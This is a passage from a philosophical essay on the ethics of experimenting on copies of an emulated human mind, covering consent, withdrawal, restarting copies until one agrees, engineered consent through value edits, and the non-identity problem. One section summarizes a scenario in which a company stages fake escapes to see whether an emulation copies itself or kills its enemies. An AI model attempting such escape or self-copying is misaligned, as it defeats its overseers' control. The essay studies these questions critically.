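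Leaving the threat unspoken would not be enough either. Kiener mentions the argument that prisoners may feel unable to refuse anything their guards ask. Copy 17 depends on the team even more than a prisoner depends on the guards, so the team would have to tell it what would happen if it refused, and give it some reason to believe them.

### What a refusal would cost

Deleting every copy that refuses is the cheapest policy, but it makes the copies' consent worthless.

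If the team archives copies that refuse, it has to pay for storage, which might cost little for a copy that refuses in its first hour. Such a copy differs little from Ana's scan, which the team keeps anyway, so the team could try to store only the differences. For copy 17, archiving is better than deletion because someone might run it again. But that might never happen, and a copy that wants to see its daughter could still agree to the tests out of fear of being stopped.

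How much pressure the policy puts on a copy to agree depends on what happens to the copies that do. If the team archives every copy when its tests end, a copy that refuses is archived three weeks early and loses only three weeks in a laboratory. If the team deletes the copies that agree and archives those that refuse, refusing is safer. Agreement would then be good evidence that the copy cared about the research, though copies might rarely agree.

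Letting a copy keep running after it refuses comes closest to the position of an ordinary volunteer, who can say no and get on with her life. But even 100 refusals would tie up about a twentieth of the world's projected AI computing capacity, and the copies would still need it after the experiment ended. Running them more slowly would reduce the number of chips in use at any one time, but thirty subjective years take the same amount of computation at any speed. A team with this policy would have to set aside enough computation for a whole life each time it started a copy. It would probably start one copy, ask for its consent, and think hard before starting another, rather than start 200 at once.

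Refusals would hurt the study's budget more than its results. In an ordinary trial, volunteers may differ from people who decline in health, income or temperament, so the results may not hold for everyone. This is less of a concern with copies of Ana, because those that agree share their whole past with those that refuse. The team could also wait until copies had agreed to take part before randomly assigning them to the edited and unedited groups.

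### Stopping later

Point 9 of *The Nuremberg Code* lets subjects end an experiment only if they have reached a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible to them. *The evolution of withdrawal* notes that this is more restrictive than later versions of the right, which some commentators describe as unconditional. Under point 9, a copy could leave if it judged that it was in too much agony to continue, but not because it was bored or had decided to spend its remaining days on something else.

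The current rule is broader. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), a statement of ethical principles for medical research, requires researchers to tell people that they may refuse, or withdraw their consent "at any time without reprisal" (quoted in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*). By this standard, copy 17 could leave on the second day even if its only reason was boredom.

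Kant's remarks on servants also support a right to stop. Kleingeld explains that servants may revoke their consent and end the contract. Kant added that nobody can make such a contract for life, and that the servant as well as the master may judge when use has become abuse. However, he also let masters fetch back servants who ran away. If copy 17 agrees to serve until the team deletes it, it has made a contract for life, even though the contract lasts only three weeks. This differs from a dying woman taking a three-week job, because her employer does not arrange for her to die at the end of it.

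Copy 17 can't leave the experiment and go home, as a person in an ordinary trial can. If the team deletes every copy that withdraws, withdrawing only gets a copy deleted sooner, which is hard to reconcile with a right to withdraw "without reprisal". A copy that withdraws has to end up no worse off than if it had finished, so the team must choose between archiving it and keeping it running, as it does after a refusal.

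Rollback allows a subtler abuse. Suppose copy 17 withdraws on Friday. The team could return it to Thursday's saved state, remove whatever had upset it, and carry on. Copy 17 would not remember withdrawing and might seem content. This would not respect its withdrawal, just as a surgeon does not respect a patient's refusal by giving her a drug that makes her forget it and then asking again. If the team restores an earlier state of copy 17, it should at least tell the copy what it decided on Friday and why, and let it decide again.

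The World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei lets people ask for their identifiable data to be withdrawn from a health database. If that right covered copies, copy 17's data would include its own saved states, and removing all of them would delete the copy. Copy 17 might choose that for itself, but neither the team nor Ana should be able to do it on privacy grounds.

Withdrawals would weaken the research more than refusals at the start. Some edits may do harm only after a long time, and the copies they harm are the most likely to leave. If the team analysed only the copies that finished, a damaging edit could look safe. The team could ask departing copies for permission to study their saved states, but the copies could refuse.

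### Restarting until a copy agrees

If a copy refuses, a team could delete it, start another from Ana's scan and ask again until one agrees. The team could then claim to respect every refusal, because it never tests a copy that has said no.

The answers can vary because the copies start to diverge at once. Suppose one copy in ten would agree and the answers are independent. The chance that 22 copies all refuse is then 0.9^22, or about 0.098, so starting 22 copies gives the team roughly a 90 percent chance of at least one yes. If only one copy in a hundred would agree, the team would need to start about 230 for the same chance. To fill all 200 places at a rate of one in ten, the team would need to start about 2,000 copies, and would delete about 1,800 of them for saying no.

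On Kleingeld's account, someone who makes consent a condition of using people must respond to a refusal by looking for other acceptable means, postponing the aim or giving it up. The team that restarts Ana's copy after a refusal does none of these, and loses only a few minutes of computing. Kleingeld says the dictator who picks consenting victims for fun would pick the loudest protesters instead if she felt like it. The team has a more respectable motive, perhaps to satisfy an ethics committee, but it also uses consent only to select its subjects. The answers determine which copy of Ana it tests, but have almost no influence on whether it tests one. The team also uses the copies that refuse, since it starts each of them to get a yes, and none of them agreed to exist on those terms.

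The team can reply that it tests only willing copies, whatever happened to the others. This reply has some merit. A recruiter for an ordinary trial may call nine people who decline before a tenth agrees, and the tenth person's consent is no less valid because of those refusals. If every copy is a separate person, one copy's refusal cannot bind the next.

The nine people who turned down the recruiter go on with their lives, but the team deleted the nine copies that refused. The team would also have deleted the tenth copy for refusing, so that copy agreed under threat of deletion. Asking copies is like recruiting people only if the copies can refuse safely. If one copy in ten agreed and the team kept the rest running, it would have 1,800 people to look after in order to get 200 subjects, and it might run out of computing power before it had enough volunteers. A team that accepted this, and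 was prepared to end up with no experiment, could fairly say that it had made its use of each copy conditional on that copy's consent.

The reply also assumes that the copies are different people. If they are all Ana, the team is asking one woman the same question repeatedly and making sure she does not remember her last answer. A defender of the research who relies on Ana's signature to cover the copies is treating them all as Ana, and so cannot dismiss nine refusals as coming from other people.

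Nine people with the tenth copy's memories and values have just heard the same proposal and turned it down. Most of us would want to know that before we signed anything, so the tenth copy's consent is not properly informed if the team hides it. Fewer copies will probably agree, however, if the team tells them about earlier refusals.

A real right to withdraw would also make it less useful to restart the copy until it agrees. When nine copies in ten refuse, the tenth may have agreed because of a passing mood. People often make decisions in such moods, and the decisions are still their own. But a copy that agreed on an unusually cheerful morning may well want to leave by the evening, and a team that had to let it go would gain little from the restarts.

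The team might also change its approach between starts by trying a warmer voice, or by mentioning Ana's mother first. After a few hundred restarts, the team would know which words persuade her, and the copy that finally heard those words would not know how the team had chosen them. Kleingeld does not count consent as genuine if it results from manipulation, and this looks like manipulation even if every sentence the copy hears is true.

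### Whether a free and informed yes is enough

Suppose the team does everything properly. Copy 17 has all the facts, would keep running if it refused, can leave at any time, and says yes the first time anyone asks.

Some philosophers think a person can agree on such terms and still be used merely as a means. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Nancy Davis, a mother cannot afford a good education for her children. A rich man offers to send them to excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. She understands what he wants and why. He does not threaten to make her worse off than if they had never met, and she can prevent the arrangement by saying no. Many people still think he would be merely using her, because he takes unfair advantage of her need.

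A laboratory could make copies a similar proposal. Suppose the team promises thirty years of ordinary running to any copy that first accepts six months of painful tests. If a copy refuses, the team runs it for only one hour a month. Copy 17 would have an excellent reason to accept. But the team controls the only supply of running time, which copy 17 cannot do without, and can demand almost anything in return.

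Kleingeld can explain part of what is wrong in the mother's case. If "slave" has its usual meaning, the rich man must intend from the beginning to use her whether or not she goes on agreeing, so he fails the consent test even though she agreed. If she can resign at any time, he passes, but Kleingeld would still say that nobody should ask another person to agree to degrading treatment. The terms matter too, since there would be little to object to if he offered her an ordinary job with fixed hours for the same school fees. A copy would likewise have much less to complain about if the tests were short and painless and it got something it valued in return, such as more running time or a donation to dementia research.

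Consent is only the first of the ten points in *The Nuremberg Code*, and the others apply even to willing subjects. Point 5 forbids any experiment that researchers have prior reason to expect will cause death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps" where they also serve as subjects. If deletion counts as death, Ana's team would break this rule even if all 200 copies had volunteered. Ines, the researcher who arranges to be scanned, could hardly appeal to the exception, because only her copy faces deletion.

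Bostrom and Shulman hold that informed consent does not reliably protect AIs, even those as capable as a human adult. One reason is that someone can engineer the consent, and another is that someone can copy an unusually compliant individual in bulk. A laboratory might scan a thousand volunteers, start a few copies of each, and find one person whose copies nearly always say yes. It could then fill every future experiment with copies of that person. Every consent could still be valid, since each copy might be informed, free to leave and sincerely willing.

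Consent normally protects more people than the one who gives it. When a trial is too painful or pays too little, volunteers stay away, and the researchers have to improve it. A laboratory with a scan of one very willing person never has to, and a copy that would have refused cannot force better terms, because nobody starts it. For similar reasons, Bostrom and Shulman say that we should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created. That rule would limit the experiment even if every copy agreed to take part.

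### Protection from outside the laboratory

All these conditions depend on the team keeping its word, and copy 17 cannot force it to. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, treats this dependence as the central problem with making emulations. By the definition he uses, you are vulnerable to someone if you need something to flourish, only they can provide it, and they are free to withhold it. An emulation needs somebody else's computer just to keep existing. Adults choose to accept serious vulnerability when they board a plane, but an emulation cannot choose anything before it exists.

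Chomanski imagines a genie who makes an offer to a man called Balthasar. The genie will turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but will also implant a device that lets only Balthasar alter the child's personality or kill the child at the press of a button. It is permissible for Balthasar to accept if everyone in his world can be trusted to act justly, but not if everyone enjoys cruelty. Scientists who make emulations have the same power in a world of mostly self-interested people, so whether they may go ahead depends largely on what restrains them.

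The obvious ways to restrain the scientists are licensing, monitoring and punishment. Chomanski doubts that these would work well, because the people who enforce them are self-interested too. He finds little solid evidence that the boards that review research on humans protect their subjects, partly because nobody has workable criteria for judging the boards' performance. He also cites studies that found no effect on children's wellbeing from investigations by child protection services. This is a problem for Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion that digital minds may need something like those services. But weak evidence that review boards help doesn't show that subjects would be safe without them, so it doesn't justify having no oversight.

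Chomanski proposes competition instead. Emulations could earn money, pay agencies to protect them, and change agencies if dissatisfied. They might also choose their citizenship, so that governments had to compete for their taxes. This could work for emulations with careers, but not for Ana's copies, who have no wages, cannot leave the laboratory and mostly run for less than three weeks.

Ana could pay someone to defend her copies. Chomanski notes that if emulation preserved personal identity, people could arrange protection for their emulated lives before the scan. Ana could do the same even if her copies are other people, much as parents insure their children. This would be better than signing a consent form for the tests, because she is free to arrange the copies' protection but has no right to consent for them.

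Chomanski suggests letting other people sue on behalf of emulated animals, which cannot sign contracts, and keep some of the damages. The same arrangement could help short-lived copies, but deleting a copy removes both the victim and the best witness. An outside body could therefore hold the saved states, and the team could be forbidden to delete any copy until someone from that body had spoken to it. This would also make the copies less vulnerable, as Chomanski defines the term, because the team would no longer decide alone whether they continued to exist.

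Restarting would be harder to detect. Chomanski suggests that monitoring energy use might expose secret laboratories. But if the team ran each of its 1,800 refusing copies for ten minutes, that would add only about twelve and a half days to the experiment's 2,000 days of running time, an increase of less than one percent that nobody would notice on an electricity bill. Inspectors would need a log of every start that the team could not alter. They would need it from the first day, because a team could go through 22 copies in an afternoon. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* calls for oversight to be in place before anyone needs it.

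Bostrom and Shulman propose an inspector that is itself a digital mind. It would have full access to a private computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the visit so that no legitimate secrets leaked. That would suit both the team and the copies, whose private thoughts are on the same machines. But discarding the memories amounts to a rollback, so someone would have to ask for the inspector's consent too.

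## Editing the mind that is asked to agree

An unedited copy that agrees to take part when the team asks may be frightened or badly informed, but its answer comes from a mind formed by Ana's life. Three-quarters of the copies in her experiment are variants, and the software that changes a variant's memory or mood could also change its answer. Consent is engineered when someone obtains it by shaping the mind of the person who gives it.

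### What an edit does to the will

Deception and coercion, the two wrongs that Kantians discuss most, both work through the victim's own will. Someone who borrows money on a false promise gives the lender a false fact and relies on him to consider it and agree. A mugger relies on his victim to prefer losing her wallet to getting hurt. Both victims keep their own purposes and can be angry the next day about what was done to them. Edits to a person's mind vary in how much of that will, those purposes and that capacity for anger they leave intact.

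Suppose the team doubles the number of digits that a copy can hold in working memory. The edit bypasses the copy's will but doesn't change it. If nobody asked the copy first, the edit is most like surgery without the patient's consent, which is wrong even when it goes well. But the edit leaves the copy's judgement intact, so the copy can still complain or ask the team to reverse the change. If the copy agreed beforehand, the edit is much like any other experimental treatment.

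Memory edits come closer to deception. If the team erases a copy's memories of its daughter and then asks whether it would mind staying for three weeks, the copy may well give a sincere but wrong answer, because it thinks nobody is waiting for it. Nobody has lied to it, but it has lost the memories that people sometimes use to catch a lie. Telling the copy that it has a daughter would correct the false belief but might not correct the answer, because people may not care much about a child they can't remember.

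The team can change a copy's mood without giving it any false beliefs. A copy made cheerful and trusting may know all about the deletion and simply mind it less. It matters whether the edit comes before or after the copy agrees. A patient who agrees to have a tooth out and then takes a sedative has consented, and the sedative helps her go through with her decision. If the dentist slips her the sedative before she signs the consent form, her signature is worth very little. Similarly, a copy could agree to the tests while unedited and ask the team to keep it calm during them. A right to withdraw is no use to a copy that nothing can upset, so the team would still have to return it to its usual mood from time to time.

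Editing a copy's values replaces its will. Suppose the team changes a copy so that it cares about the research more than anything else, including its daughter. The variant has heard no lies and faces no threats. If the team tells it everything and would really let it go, it sincerely agrees to be tested. It could refuse, it shares the team's aim, and it would gladly give up any other plans, so testing it is not wrong under accounts of mere use based on possible consent or end sharing. Those accounts rely on a conflict between what the team wants and what the subject wants, and the edit has removed that conflict. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, quotes Joseph Raz's remark that "coercion and manipulation subject the will of one person to that of another". A threat does this only while it lasts, but the variant will go on wanting what the team chose.

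On Kleingeld's account, the team still acts wrongly, because a team that edits a copy so that it agrees is not treating the copy's consent as a limit on what it may do.

People can also agree beforehand to a change in their values. Bostrom and Shulman count breaking unwanted habits and addictions among the benefits of being able to modify minds. If a copy asks the team to make it less jealous, the copy itself is directing the change. This is harder to say when a copy agrees to become devoted to something it now finds unimportant, because its new values will determine whether it ever regrets the change.

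### Emma and engineered consent

Emma, the emulation that Bradley and Saad imagine, undergoes nearly every kind of edit. Their story is set in 2080, decades after disasters led governments to ban AI systems more advanced than the best of 2030. The ban does not cover brain emulation, so a company called OpenMind builds Emma by averaging its volunteers' brain scans, which leaves her with no single original. At first she has hardly any beliefs or desires. She then passes through a state like dreaming or psychosis, and eventually thinks as coherently as an adult human.

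OpenMind wants a worker who is useful and safe. It tricks Emma into believing that she has escaped into the real world, and watches whether she tries to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she makes the wrong choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. It finds that she does office work best when she thinks she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation, so it can keep resetting her to that state. Automatic adjustments make her feel stress or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. She comes to hold the company's chosen values deeply, and they feel authentic to her, but OpenMind also gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on them. This stage lasts about ten million subjective years, and testing groups of her copies takes another ten billion.

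Bradley and Saad doubt that OpenMind could justify all this by obtaining Emma's consent. The consent would come too late, because Emma cannot agree to anything until OpenMind has shaped her into someone who can. She also could not be properly informed, because the company has to deceive her for its tests to work. Bradley and Saad add that, as with donating a kidney to a stranger, treatment that would normally do severe harm and mainly benefits other people requires stronger evidence of consent than routine medicine does. Finally, Emma's mind changes so drastically that her agreement at one stage does not guarantee her agreement at the next.

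Ana's team could avoid some of these problems. An unedited copy can think clearly from its first minute, so the team could start one and ask for its consent before editing it. The team would not need to stage any escapes. If the team wanted to hide from each copy which edit it had received, the copy could agree to that in advance, as volunteers in drug trials agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo.

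The need for stronger evidence is harder to meet. A committee assessing a kidney donor might check that the donor is calm, consistent and able to give reasons. A good enough edit to a variant's values would produce all of these signs, so even a week of interviews could show the committee only that the edit had worked. A team that planned several edits would also have to ask for consent before each one, and after the first it would be asking a mind it had already changed.

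### The case for making willing minds

A defender of the research might stop claiming that anyone agreed to the edit, and argue instead that researchers do not treat a willing subject merely as a means, however the subject became willing. Steve Petersen has made the best case for a similar view. *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007) first defended designing robots that want to serve, and *Designing People to Serve* (2011) develops the argument with an imaginary machine called the Person-o-Matic.

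The machine makes a person to almost any specification, from metal or living cells, at the push of a button. Petersen begins with buttons he thinks we have little reason to object to. One makes an ordinary baby. Another makes someone who is never tempted by tobacco or who takes unusual pleasure in mathematics. Another makes someone who likes nothing better than helping other people, and the last ones make people who love doing laundry, or who love looking after your children in particular. Petersen asks us to imagine that natural selection, in the distant future, had produced people who love mathematics or helping others. They would surely be as free as we are, and he does not see how an exact duplicate made by the machine could be less free.

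He also answers the Kantian objection. People who love laundry are a means to our clean clothes, but they are also pursuing an end of their own, so we do not use them *merely* as means. If they reasoned their way out of their love of laundry, it would be wrong to make them continue. If they still loved it after people stopped wearing clothes, we would owe them dirty clothes to wash.

By the same reasoning, Ana's team could edit the scan so that the variant wants, from its first moment, to take part in the research. The edit would not override the variant's wishes, because the variant never had different ones.

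Petersen's own limits seem to rule this out. He says it would be wrong to design people who crave tasks that are dangerous for them, and an experiment that ends in deletion is at least dangerous. He also distinguishes designing a new mind from brainwashing one that already has contrary desires, so his argument does not support editing a copy that is already running. He admits that he sometimes cannot shake the feeling that something is ethically "fishy" about his conclusion, but he gives this feeling little weight because people have so often had similar feelings about anyone unlike themselves.

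### Sun Probe and self-respect

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, reject Petersen's conclusion. One of their examples, from a comic novel by Douglas Adams, is a cow that wants to be eaten and offers itself to diners. They think the cow's makers wronged it by giving it a mind like ours but no sense that its life matters more than someone's meal. They propose that any AI with the moral status of a human should have an appropriate appreciation of its own value.

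Their Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft, is a harder case. Its first act is to begin a three-day plunge into the Sun, sending back scientific findings until it dissolves. Its makers gave it values and emotions that make this the greatest possible joy, and it knows they did so and is glad. Schwitzgebel and Garza would condemn anyone who made such a being kill itself to test the temperature of a can of soda, but a passionate human scientist might think a mission to the Sun worth dying for.

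Ana's experiment shares something with both. The combined results from all 200 copies might be very valuable, but each variant contributes only one result among 150. Bradley and Saad think OpenMind acts wrongly when it creates copies of Emma just to test them, even if being tested is one of their deepest desires.

Schwitzgebel and Garza worry about how Sun Probe came to have its values. They compare it with Second Probe, which has loving robot parents, goes to school, starts out with childish values and slowly grows into a career as a solar scientist. By the time Second Probe launches itself at the Sun, it may be identical to Sun Probe except in its memories. They think Second Probe's decision is more fully its own than Sun Probe's is. They therefore also propose that an AI with a human-like ability to reflect on its values should have enough time and experience to explore them and perhaps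 change them.

A variant with edited values resembles Second Probe in remembering a childhood, a schooling and a working life, but that life led to Ana's values, which the team has replaced. The variant may remember holding its newborn daughter and yet care little whether it ever sees her again. Sun Probe at least knows why it wants what it wants, but the variant will be mistaken about this unless the team explains the edit. Even then, a ten-day run gives it little time to think about the explanation.

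In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025), Schwitzgebel argues that some willing minds lack self-respect, wherever their values came from. His example is Klara, the artificial companion in a Kazuo Ishiguro novel, who would give her life for even a modest improvement in the life of the girl she serves. Schwitzgebel thinks a soldier who falls on a grenade to save a child is probably admirable, but that dying to save the child's left hand would be a mistake. He contrasts Klara with Cam, a man who has cleaned the student cafeteria at Schwitzgebel's university since graduating there in the 1980s and enjoys the work. A robot like Cam would leave if conditions became bad, and would not give up its motorcycle just because someone else wanted it.

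The team could check a variant's consent by proposing painful and obviously pointless tests, without intending to carry them out. If the variant accepts those as readily as the real ones, its agreement to the real ones means little. But a laboratory that knew about this check could edit its variants to refuse pointless tests and accept every scheduled one.

Schwitzgebel admits he has no full account of when reasonable sacrifice becomes a lack of self-respect. He would also allow an exception if creating one safe and obedient AI were the only way to save humanity, but a study of safer enhancements falls far short of that condition.

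### Whether it matters how a mind came to be willing

Bales argues that making willing servants impairs their autonomy, or ability to govern themselves, partly because of what such servants want. He borrows Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to entertain. She at least has some desires of her own, whereas a pure servant would want to vacuum or cook only because somebody else wanted a clean room or a meal.

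The other part is about where the servants' desires came from. Bales uses Alfred Mele's story of two graduate students. Ann is industrious, while Beth works less hard but is thriving in her own way. The dean hypnotises Beth and turns her into Ann's psychological twin, at least in the respects he cares about. Although the two are now much alike, only Ann seems to govern herself.

If Bales is right about Beth, Petersen cannot assume that two people who are exactly alike must be equally free. Beth differs from Ann mainly in her past, where it is easy to see what went wrong, so her story is less decisive about a person who had no earlier character to lose. Bales limits his argument to minds that come into existence already wanting to serve, and sets aside those whose earlier desires someone has overwritten. He therefore has to argue separately that people who design a mind to carry out their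 own wishes fail to respect its agency. He accepts that a mind with many other desires, including some it could get rid of, might remain autonomous even if its makers ensured that it would serve people to some extent.

The variants fall between these cases. A copy that the team edits after it has run for a day is in Beth's position. If the team edits the scan before starting it, nobody who is awake loses any values, and the team can say that it has made somebody new. But the team could also start a copy, stop it after one second, make the same edit and restart it, which would produce almost exactly the same variant. It is hard to believe that one second determines whether the team may rely on the variant's consent.

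In both cases the team chose the answer. If the first edit had produced a refusal, a team determined to get agreement would have adjusted the edit and tried again, much as it might restart an unedited copy until one agreed. Chomanski's objection to Petersen in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019), as Schwitzgebel summarises it, is that making servile beings shows the vice of manipulativeness. That describes this team well, whether it edits a copy before or after it wakes.

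This complaint does not apply to every edit. Bostrom and Shulman hold that giving AIs particular motivations is not generally wrong, although some ways of doing it may be. If the team edits a scan only to improve memory, and the variant also turns out keener on the research, the team has not engineered the variant's consent. But the team now has a reason to doubt the variant's answer, and should find out why the variant is keener before accepting that answer.

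### How far Ana speaks for a variant

Ana's agreement was useful evidence of what an unedited copy would say, though it could not replace asking the copy. It is about equally good evidence for a variant with a better memory for digits, because that variant loves and fears the same things as Ana. A variant that has lost its memory of meeting the team does not remember saying yes, so it can hardly feel bound by a promise. If the team has changed a variant's values, Ana's agreement is poor evidence of what it would say. She could not know what someone with those values would want, because the experiment is partly meant to find that out.

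If an edit makes a variant more devoted to the research, the variant shares the team's aim because of the edit, and the same edit might have worked on a scan of someone who hated the idea. If the edit makes the variant less devoted, the team cannot appeal to Ana's aims, because the variant no longer has them. Doing so would be like holding a convert to the vows of his former church. The fact that the scan came from a volunteer does not improve either variant's consent.

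People also change without being edited, and Ana at seventy may have less in common with her present self than a mildly edited variant does. But nobody would think of experimenting on her at seventy because of a form she had signed decades earlier.

This is a serious problem for defenders who rely on shared origin. The purpose of the experiment is to study the variants, and Ana is least able to speak for those whose values the team has changed. Emma is an extreme case, since she comes from thousands of people and may not share the values of any of them.

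### Letting an earlier state veto a change

Bostrom and Shulman worry that someone could adopt a new motive without foreseeing its drawbacks, and then be unwilling to go back because of that motive. One safeguard they list is to let an earlier saved state of the mind observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it.

Ana's team could do this by saving each copy before editing it. After the edited variant had run for a day or two, the team would start the saved copy, let it talk to the variant and ask it whether the change should stand. The saved copy would still have Ana's values. If it was horrified while the variant was content, the edit probably caused the variant's contentment. This would be a much better check for engineered consent than interviewing the variant alone.

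It is less clear what should happen after a veto. If the team restores the saved state in place of the variant, it erases someone who may be happy and want to continue. The judge and the variant are awake at the same time and can argue with each other, so even if an earlier self might have some authority over changes to one continuing life, the judge has no more right to end the variant's existence than Ana had to volunteer the variant. The veto would be safer if it stopped the team from testing that variant further or reusing the edit, and left the variant archived or running.

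An earlier state may also be a poor judge. If the original was a bigot and the edit made the variant fair-minded, the earlier state might well veto the improvement. It might also approve a harmful edit because it met the variant on the second day, before the harm had shown.

The team would also control the judge and could restart the saved state until one version approved. Bostrom and Shulman point out that experiments on exact copies could identify a mind's psychological weaknesses and perfect attacks that would work on every copy of that person. Someone outside the laboratory would therefore have to run the hearing. The judges are people too, so if each of the 150 variants had its own, the team would have another 150 people to look after.

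Even a fair hearing would not replace the variant's consent, because the judge, an unedited copy, can approve the edit but cannot consent to tests on somebody else. A team that wanted both approval and consent would have to ask the judge before the edit and the variant before the tests. If the two disagreed, the team would have to stop testing without deleting either.

### Removing the ability to choose

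All of Ana's variants can still set ends and act on principles. Suppose the team went further with one copy and switched off the parts of its emulated brain that let it weigh reasons and make decisions. This variant might still feel hunger and fear, and perhaps repeat a few phrases, but it could not agree to anything or refuse. Kant's formula protects the capacity to set ends, so the team might argue that it no longer covers this variant and that any test on the variant is permissible.

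This could not excuse switching off the capacity. The team was dealing with a person when it made the edit, and it took away what the formula tells us to respect. A lender who discovers a lie can demand his money back, and the victim of a mugging can go to the police, but the variant cannot even recognise that anyone has wronged it. This edit is the strongest candidate for a worse breach of Kant's rule than engineering a person's consent.

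The copy might have agreed to the edit while it still could. For Kleingeld, genuine consent could mean that the team did not use the copy merely as a means. On Fahmy's stricter account, the copy's consent would probably not be enough, because the edit destroys its capacity for morality.

A team could try to avoid the problem by making the change in the scan before running it. No running copy would then lose its ability to choose, and the result might seem more like a new kind of animal than an injured person. Kant would offer such a being little protection. He objected to cruelty to animals because it makes people harder toward one another, not because he thought animals had moral claims of their own. Schwitzgebel and Garza would advise against creating such a being. They think anyone who designs a mind with less than a human ability to reflect on its values should also make it incapable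 of pleasure, pain and conscious thought, to avoid creating beings whose moral status is unclear.

Kantians may have a better reply. Schwitzgebel and Garza note that most philosophers who base moral status on higher mental capacities still want to include infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities. One way is to count the potential for those capacities, including potential that someone had in the past or would have had in different circumstances. This variant's potential is unusually clear because the team still has Ana's complete scan and could restore the missing parts, which makes the variant more like a patient under anaesthetic than like an animal.

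Not every potential to become a person can confer moral status, or every computer large enough to run an emulation would have the moral status of a person. Bostrom and Shulman say that even if technology could turn a large boulder into a superintelligence, boulders would not have morally relevant potential. They suggest that such potential depends partly on how close something is to becoming the more capable being. A whole mind with one ability switched off is very close to being a person, much closer than the visual areas of a brain running by themselves.

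A copy could reasonably agree to spend a day in this state, as a patient agrees to a general anaesthetic, if the team restored its ability to choose that evening and asked whether it wanted to continue. If the team instead deleted the variant that evening, the copy would never again be able to object.

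## Whether a person made for research can complain of it

Another defence of the research does not rely on anyone's consent. Copy 40 is an unedited copy that runs for ten days. Suppose its days are pleasant, with two hours of tests each morning and the rest of the time free for reading, music and talking to other copies. If it complains on the ninth day, the team can answer that without the experiment it would not be there to complain. In full, the argument is:

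1. Without the experiment, copy 40 would never have run.
2. Its ten days are worth having.
3. So the experiment does not leave copy 40 worse off than it would otherwise have been.
4. An act wrongs a person only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
5. So the experiment does not wrong copy 40.

If this is right, the mere-means objection fails, because using a person merely as a means is supposed to wrong that person.

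### The non-identity problem

The argument comes from the non-identity problem, the puzzle of how an act can wrong someone who would not have existed without it. Small accidents of timing determine who is born. If your parents had waited a month, a different egg and sperm would have met, and their child would have been someone else. A policy that would improve living conditions in two hundred years would also change who was alive to enjoy them. This seems to imply that we have no obligation to promote the well-being of distant generations. Kavka (1982), in *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, credits Robert Adams, Derek Parfit and Thomas Schwartz with independently discovering this implication.

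One standard example comes from David Boonin's 2014 book on the subject, which Kershnar reviewed. A doctor tells Wilma that if she takes pills for two months before conceiving, her child will be healthy. She conceives at once, and her child is blind. Most people think she did something wrong. But if she had waited, she would have conceived a different child, so her blind son, who is glad to be alive, cannot say that she should have waited for his sake.

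Kavka's own example is harsher. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a wealthy man who pays a couple $50,000 under a binding contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as his slave. The child suffers but has a life worth living. Kazez (2010), in *The Ethics of Procreation*, adds that the couple wants to buy a yacht, and that the master is fairly enlightened, so the child grows up without wishing he had never been born. Kavka calls what the couple did "outrageous", even though they would have had a different child or none if they had refused.

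To explain why, Kavka proposed extending Kant's rule to forbid treating either rational beings or their creation merely as a means. The couple created a child to pay for a boat. Ana's team starts copy 40 to fill a place in a comparison group, so on Kavka's principle the team acts wrongly as soon as it starts the copy, before anyone tests or deletes it. Kavka also considered the idea that parents can act wrongly toward a child by giving it a "restricted" life. A life of ten days in a laboratory would seem restricted, however pleasant.

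Kazez changes the story so that nobody uses the child. A couple who simply want a baby are visiting a state where every child born becomes a slave at eighteen. They have no contraception with them and do not wait until they get home. Kazez thinks they also act wrongly. If so, Kavka's principle cannot explain every case of wrongful creation, though it may still be right about people who create others for money or data.

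### Being worse off and being wronged

Boonin accepts the conclusion that most philosophers try to avoid, that it is not wrong to create a person whose life is worth living and who could not have existed without its hardships. This applies to the slave child as well as to Wilma's son, though the couple may still have done wrong by selling a child. He thinks we find this hard to accept because most people whose lives go badly are worse off than they might have been, so we learn to treat hardship as a sign that someone has made them worse off. That sign is misleading in non-identity cases, and we find it hard to keep the difference in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that philosophers who do keep the difference in mind still think some of these choices are wrong.

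Many courts have reasoned much as Boonin does. In "wrongful life" cases, a child with a genetic disorder sues medical staff who failed to test for the disorder properly or to warn the parents. Most courts have rejected such claims because the child would not have existed if the staff had done their jobs.

But Wilma could not have had that particular child without his blindness, whereas the team could start copy 40 on the same machine at the same moment and then keep it running. Boonin defends only the creation of people who could not have existed without their hardships, so his argument does not cover the deletion of copy 40.

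The team would need something like David Heyd's view to cover deletion. Heyd thinks that when we decide whether to create someone, that person has no moral status that could count against our choice, perhaps even if we could have given the same person a better life. He applies this even to lives not worth living. A team that relied on Heyd would not need the second premise, and could start copies whose ten days were nothing but pain. Few people who find the original defence attractive would want to accept that.

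The defence looks even stranger when applied to the variants, because it gives the team a better excuse for a drastic edit than for a mild one. Suppose the team edits a scan before starting it, and the variant wakes with a poor memory. If the edit is mild, the same person could presumably have run without it, so the variant can complain of being worse off. If the edit is so drastic that an unedited copy would have been somebody else, the variant cannot make this complaint.

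Seana Shiffrin rejects the fourth premise. In her best-known example, someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits you on the head. You keep the gold and are better off overall, but the giver has still harmed you. Shiffrin thinks we may harm people without their consent to save them from something worse, as when a rescuer breaks a man's arm while dragging him from a burning car, but not merely to give them a benefit. Copy 40 did not exist before the team started it, so starting it did not save it from anything worse. Its ten days are therefore a benefit like the gold, and do not excuse any harm that comes with them.

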